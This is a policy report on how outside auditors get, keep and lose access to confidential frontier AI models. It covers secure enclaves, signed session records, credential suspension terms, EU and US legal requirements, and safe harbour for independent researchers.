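OpenMined ran the first trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own. Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype at the University of Cambridge in 2025. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first trial with a confidential commercial model and confidential questions. Its partners included the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing.

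| | OpenMined, Anthropic and UK institute | *Attestable Audits* | Google DeepMind and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, at most 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size not public |
| Test | Five rows of a public biology dataset | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons and the Singapore institute |
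| Hardware | An Nvidia H100 graphics chip | An ordinary processor | An Nvidia H100 graphics chip |
| Reported cost | 28 minutes on a joint call, including 71 seconds to move the data and run the test | $5.80 per 100,000 word fragments, against $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave | Under 5 per cent extra computing, plus legal work and code review |
| Protection | Hid stand-ins for the weights and questions from the other side, but not the model's design | Designed to hide weights and questions, but used public ones | Hid the weights from the evaluators, and the prompts and answers from Google DeepMind |

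The Cambridge prototype was far too slow for a real audit. It produced 1.84 word fragments a second, so a single enclave would take more than three years to produce 300,000 answers of 500 words each. Schnabl and colleagues say their enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip, but their prices imply about 48 times. The lower figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it in memory, and it scored 51 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 59 per cent for the uncompressed version.

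Newer graphics chips with built-in enclaves avoid most of this slowdown. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion parameters on an H100 and found that the enclave reduced throughput by about 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests, and by 15 per cent with one. Large models are still a problem because an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. A model that takes up 2,000 gigabytes would need at least 25 of them working together, which Trask and colleagues leave to future work.

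The Gemini trial offers good protection against accidental leaks, but less against a dishonest developer. An enclave's guarantees depend on the cloud company and the chip maker not working together to break them. Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and checked the attestation report. Google also could not replace all of its private code with open-source functions in time, so the evaluators could not inspect everything that ran. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. Brundage and colleagues reserve their highest level of assurance for audits that can rule out significant deception by the developer. In January 2026 they considered such audits not yet feasible, and the Gemini trial does not appear to have changed that.

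Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues note that running a test on several makers' chips only partly helps. The auditor can then trust the result if at least one chip is sound, but a flaw in any of them can leak the weights or the questions. An enclave also hides misuse from the developer, who cannot see the prompts. Enclaves are therefore currently better suited to a fixed set of confidential questions than to open-ended work, where the auditor keeps writing new code that both sides have to approve.

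### A signed record for each session

A much simpler measure is for the developer to sign a record of what it served in each session. The table shows the record for Anna's session on the morning of 3 March.

| Field | Value | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 3 March, 10:00 to 11:00, with the token's number | Anna's own log |
| Model | Heron preview, build 17 | The developer's release records |
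| Weights | A 256-bit fingerprint of the file | Recalculate it from the stored file |
| Standing instructions | A fingerprint of the text | Recalculate it from the text |
| Settings | Safety filters off, high reasoning effort | Repeat some questions with the same settings |
| Known differences from the public version | Filters off, reasoning text visible | Compare with the public version after release |
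| Requests and answers | A fingerprint of the full exchange | Recalculate it from Anna's copy |

The fingerprints reveal nothing useful about the weights or the instructions, so the developer can share them safely. The system that runs the model should produce the record automatically, because a person filling in a form would write down what they believe is running. If a routing error sends Anna to build 18, an automatic record will show it the same day. Honest mistakes like this are probably more common than deception, and the record makes it possible to catch them with almost no extra work.

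A developer willing to swap the model can also sign a false record, so the signature proves only that the developer made the statement. But if Anna keeps her copy, the developer can't later deny signing the record or claim that she misunderstood it. If an employee or a court later produces internal logs that show another build, the logs and the signed record together prove that the developer misled her.

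A false record can also conflict with other evidence. The developer might give two different fingerprints for the weights of build 17, or Anna might discover through her private questions that the model changed while the record stayed the same. An auditor working on the developer's premises could recalculate the fingerprint from the stored weights, but this would not show that those weights had produced the answers Anna received. A developer that kept its false records and internal logs consistent, and made the substitute behave much like the real model, would probably escape detection unless someone inside the company reported it.

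## Who grants access, on what terms, and who can withdraw it

Before Anna can test the Heron preview, the developer has to decide whether to admit Example Audits. After she finishes, someone has to check that nobody can still use the access. No agreed standard exists for this process, so the table shows one reasonable way to divide the work.

| Step | Who is responsible | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
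| Request | Example Audits | The questions it wants to answer, the access each one needs, and the staff involved |
| Vetting | The developer's legal staff | Checks on identity and conflicts of interest, with the decision and reasons |
| Security check | The developer's security staff, or an assessor both sides accept | A dated assessment, with deadlines for fixing any faults |
| Written agreement | A director on each side | The signed contract, including the scope and dates |
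| Issue of credentials, 1 March | The developer; Example Audits certifies its own staff | A register of every certificate, role, laptop and building pass |
| Monitoring | Each side, on its own machines | Request logs, and a list of alerts and responses |
| Breach notice, if needed | Whichever side discovers the breach | A timed notice naming the affected credentials |
| Expiry, 10 March, 18:00 | The developer | The last request the server accepted and the first it refused |
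| Closure, by 24 March | Both sides | Results of login tests, and a signed statement on deleted data |

Several teams at the developer control parts of Anna's access. One runs the model API, another runs the document store, and a third issues building passes. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison to coordinate each evaluation, as companies in other industries do. If the liaison keeps the register of credentials, the developer has a single list to check when the engagement ends.

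Vetting and the security check are separate because an honest auditor can still be careless or unlucky. The security check also has to continue after the developer issues the credentials, as it does under Anthropic's rules for outside testers.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that the agreement between developer and auditor define what the auditor may examine, how it may use and store the information, and when the developer may expand, restrict or revoke access. If the agreement doesn't say when the developer may revoke access, the developer can decide afterward what counts as a good reason for revoking it.

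The agreement also needs its own deadline for reporting a breach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. But unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, and a thief who used Anna's token to send prompts would not have reached the weights. A 72-hour limit would also be too long between the auditor and the developer, since a thief sending 40,000 requests a day could send 120,000 in that time. A phone call within an hour and a written report within a day would be more useful.

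After the credentials expire, the liaison tries each one listed in the register and records that it fails. Deletion is harder to prove, because Example Audits cannot show that no copy exists. But it can list the laptops, servers and backups it has wiped, and the developer can compare that list with its download logs.

Complete deletion may also be undesirable. Brundage and colleagues want audit records to be good enough for another auditor to verify the results. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House bill, would make licensed auditors keep the material supporting each report for at least five years. The two sides could put this material in an encrypted archive and split the key, so that neither can open it alone.

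### How dependence on access could affect findings

The developer can cancel Anna's credentials at any time, and Example Audits cannot audit closed models without such credentials. Example Audits therefore has a reason to avoid findings that would annoy the developer. It might describe a serious problem as a minor one, or leave out a result that it can't fully prove, and readers of the report would have no way to tell.

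Evaluators have acknowledged this pressure, including Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, and the three investigators of the Hugging Face breach. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff from METR and Apollo Research, write that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. They add that a fixed fee is not enough, because auditors may still believe that their future access depends on their results.

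The best evidence is the investigators' admission that it affected some of their drafting and redactions, because this concerns a specific report, although they stood by the report's conclusions. None of these statements describes an auditor reversing a finding. There also appears to be no public case of a developer cancelling an auditor's credentials over an unwelcome result. Doing so would embarrass the developer, and an auditor known for soft reports would lose the trust that makes its work valuable.

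A developer can end an auditor's access without revoking it. For example, it can let Anna's credentials expire on 10 March and turn down the next request without giving a reason. Rules about revocation therefore address only part of the problem. A contract for three audits over two years that requires written reasons for ending it early would protect the auditor better.

Having more clients would help too, but few companies build the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's annual fees. An AI auditor with four equal clients gets 25 per cent of its fees from each. Free access could create a similar dependence. The Illinois law bars auditors that have a financial interest in the developer but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether free API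 credits like METR's would count.

### Why developers want to cut access at once

If a thief gets Anna's token, the developer's staff are most likely to notice the theft, in the server's logs, and they can block the token immediately. If an outside panel had to approve every suspension and took two days, the thief could send 80,000 requests in that time to a model with its safety filters off.

The developer also bears most of the consequences if its model is stolen. It cannot recall the model, and Example Audits probably could not pay for the damage, since auditors typically have far less capital than developers. The FRONTIER Act would make licensed auditors immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The developer would then be the main target of such lawsuits, which strengthens its case for controlling who can use the model.

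An auditor can also cause harm without losing a credential. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could inadvertently pass on what they learn from one to another. An auditor's tests can go wrong, as several did in July 2026. Anthropic then paused some outside testing, and would probably have been slower to do so if it had needed each auditor's consent.

These arguments strongly support letting developers suspend access without asking anyone, but they are much weaker support for leaving a suspension in place without review. Once the server has blocked the credentials, the thief is locked out and someone else has time to examine the reason for the suspension.

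### Suspension terms that serve both sides

Brundage and colleagues call for rapid escalation and independent mediation when the two sides disagree about access, but do not set deadlines. An agreement could include the following terms:

- The developer's security staff may suspend a credential immediately if they suspect theft, misuse or a fault in the test environment. The team that built the model may not order a suspension.
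- They suspend only the affected credentials, unless they cannot tell which ones are affected.
- Within an hour, they tell the auditor what they have suspended and why. They may give details that would help an attacker to the reviewer alone.
- A reviewer whom both sides chose in advance decides within 24 hours whether the suspension should continue.
- If access resumes, the auditor gets back the testing time it lost.
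- The audit report lists each suspension, its length and the stated reason.

Suppose that at 10:25 on 6 March the developer's monitoring flags requests from Anna's software because they come from an unfamiliar country. The security staff suspend the software's credentials at 10:40. Example Audits explains that its cloud provider moved the job to another data centre. The reviewer accepts the explanation, and access resumes at 10:40 the next day.

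The suspension lasted 24 hours and ruined a 40-hour run that had started at 20:00 on 5 March and had been running for 14 hours and 40 minutes. Anna should get both periods back, which moves the end of her engagement from 18:00 on 10 March to 08:40 on 12 March. If her software had saved the run's state, 24 hours would be enough.

If the release date can't move, the developer could compensate Anna in other ways. For example, it could make up for the day she lost by raising her daily limit from 40,000 requests to about 52,000 for the rest of the engagement. Goyal and colleagues found that this kind of trade suits some audits better than others, and extra requests would not give Anna more time to think about a strange result.

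The reviewer has to understand security, keep secrets and be available at short notice. Neither side should be able to dismiss the reviewer alone. No service appears to provide such reviewers for AI audits yet. Until one does, the two sides could name a security consultant and share the cost.

A developer might still refuse to restore access after the reviewer tells it to. A court could take months to enforce the contract, so the auditor's fastest remedy is to respond in the audit report. Financial auditors who cannot get the evidence they need may have to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI auditors should likewise draw adverse inferences when a developer refuses access without adequate justification.

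A refusal is weaker evidence that a developer is hiding something if honest developers often refuse too. Suppose 10 per cent of developers are hiding a serious problem, and half of them refuse a particular request, as do 10 per cent of the others. After a refusal, the chance that the developer is hiding a serious problem rises from 10 to about 36 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.14). Anna should report the refusal prominently, but she should not conclude from it that the model is dangerous.

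### What the law requires

The EU has a legal power to demand access and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, this may mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. They match these standards to their own access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3, but this is their interpretation, and the code does not define the standards in detail.

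Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. It may appoint independent experts and request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. Article 92 gives no right of access to auditors the Commission has not appointed.

Rules for carrying out these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules commit the European Commission to specifying the technical means, conditions and time limit whenever it demands access to a model. The Commission may also set a minimum speed and capacity, which would prevent a developer from complying by offering a slow endpoint shared by several testers. The law firm CMS noted that the draft rules could have extended access to model weights and the servers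 that host them.

The Commission has had powers to enforce these duties since 2 August. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Those requests were for information rather than access to a model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, so it can probably examine only a few models closely.

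Illinois will require a narrower kind of audit under a law the governor signed on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the law's safety requirements. Developers must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", but they may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on their premises. In some audits, a developer might therefore meet its duty by providing a reading room, without issuing a credential for the model.

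According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An auditor who doesn't get the materials therefore cannot enforce the law directly.

The FRONTIER Act would go further. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced its introduction on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee, and Goyal and colleagues described it as proposed legislation in late November.

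The bill would require annual compliance audits of large developers. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need continuing assessment by a licensed auditor. Both kinds of auditor would get timely access to documents, systems and personnel. Security restrictions on licensed auditors would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and these auditors' reports would have to describe any material limit on access.

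| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who gets access | What it leaves open on credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that signed it | Outside evaluators | What "appropriate" access includes and how developers provide it |
| Article 92 of the EU's AI Act | In force, with detailed rules | The Commission and experts it appoints | The means of access, which the Commission decides case by case |
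| Illinois law | Signed; audits begin in 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | Whether the auditor needs access to the model, and who may suspend it |
| FRONTIER Act | Before a House committee | Annual auditors and licensed auditors | Whether a security suspension breaches the duty to give timely access |

The maximum EU fine for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would be about $300 million, while the maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so refusing access throughout a ten-day audit could cost $10 million. A developer that feared a damaging report before a major release might choose to pay either American penalty.

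### Developer control, an independent issuer or legal control

| | Developer control | Shared independent issuer | Access required by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether an auditor qualifies | Each developer | The issuer | A regulator, or the developer under legal criteria |
| Who can stop access | The developer | The issuer or the developer | The developer, at the risk of a penalty |
| Main advantage | Fast response to theft | One check for all developers | Auditors no longer rely on goodwill |
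| Main weakness | Auditors may fear losing access | Developers can ignore its credentials | Covers only the audits the law describes |

A shared issuer would make vetting cheaper but would not by itself make auditors independent. The developer still owns the servers, so it can refuse a valid credential or switch the model off. The issuer would also gain power over auditors, because withdrawing its approval could end an auditor's access to every developer's systems at once.

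Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that could accredit auditors, inspect their work and revoke their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. To prevent any one government or industry from controlling the AI oversight body, they suggest funding it from varied sources, letting several governments appoint board members, and filling much of the board from outside the AI and auditing industries. Such a body could also provide the reviewers for disputed suspensions.

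Governments can have legal control without carrying out the audits themselves. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that most governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models, and that private auditing avoids concentrating power over AI oversight in one institution.

The FRONTIER Act follows that approach, and would give auditors a reason to report problems even when they are tempted to please the developer. An auditor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risks, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The rule might also encourage auditors to protect themselves by listing every conceivable fault, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

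A legal right of access also needs to specify how much access the auditor gets. A developer could give Anna access to the right model but limit her to 100 requests a day. She would then need 300 days to collect the 30,000 answers she needs to study one rare behaviour. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend that rules cover access, data and computing power together for each type of audit.

Access would probably work best if the law guaranteed it and required reasons for withdrawing it, an independent body decided who qualifies and settled disputes, and the developer kept the power to suspend a credential immediately. Outside the EU's own evaluations, auditors currently have to get these protections through contracts.

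### Researchers without an agreement

Many people study public models from ordinary accounts. A researcher who looks for dangerous answers may break the developer's terms of service, and automated monitoring cannot easily distinguish this work from misuse. The image-generation company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its model could reproduce scenes from films, and banned him again after he opened a new account.

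In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Developers would promise not to sue these researchers and would protect them from account suspensions, for example by letting trusted outside organisations vet them or by offering an independent appeal.

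Brundage and colleagues support a similar safe harbour for researchers who disclose flaws responsibly, avoid taking or misusing sensitive information, and obey other laws. Researchers could be asked to show afterwards that they had met these conditions. Developers could make such promises now by publishing which tests they permit, where to report problems, and a commitment not to retaliate.

Developers have since offered some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid outsiders for finding ways around their models' safeguards, but these programmes cover particular tests and often require an application. Companies that signed the EU code also agreed not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who are given access under it and meet certain conditions. This helps researchers selected by a developer more than those working without its knowledge.

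Registering researchers in advance would prevent many mistaken bans, but it would also reveal who is testing the model. Anna uses an ordinary account to check whether the developer treats auditors differently, so registering it would defeat its purpose. She could instead write a test plan and give its fingerprint to a university or another outside organisation before she starts. If the developer banned the account, she could reveal the plan and use the fingerprint to prove that she had written it beforehand. Someone planning misuse could do the same, so the developer would still have to compare the plan with what the account did.

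### Burdens on small auditors

Security checks could exclude small auditors, because much of the cost is the same whether an auditor does one audit a year or ten. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000. If a security specialist and a yearly assessment cost an auditor $150,000, they would take half the income from one $300,000 audit but only 5 per cent of the income from ten.

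Separate checks by each developer add to a small auditor's workload. If four developers each send a questionnaire that takes 60 hours to answer, the auditor spends 240 hours, or six working weeks, on paperwork. A shared assessment that all four accept would cut this to about a week and a half.

Security requirements should depend on the access an auditor receives rather than the auditor's size, because a thief can do as much damage with a small auditor's credential as with a large one's. A university group running a benchmark on a public model needs little more than individual keys with spending limits. A group testing a pre-release model that has no safeguards needs the full set of protections.

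A small auditor can also use someone else's secure equipment. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers issue auditors monitored laptops or have them work on the developer's premises. This saves money but lets the developer watch the tests and gives it another way to cut off access. An environment run by an independent organisation and shared by several small auditors would avoid both problems, although a break-in there could affect all of them.

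Small groups could also work as subcontractors to a larger auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, subcontractors would have to meet the same confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules as the licensed auditor, but the larger auditor could supply the secure machines and handle the credentials. The Illinois law requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, which could be a barrier for new firms.

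Regulators are still working out what to require of auditors. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report each year on the number of licensed auditors, their capacity and any barriers to entry. Those reports would be more useful if they also recorded how many auditors failed a security check, what they lost as a result, and whether they passed on a second attempt.
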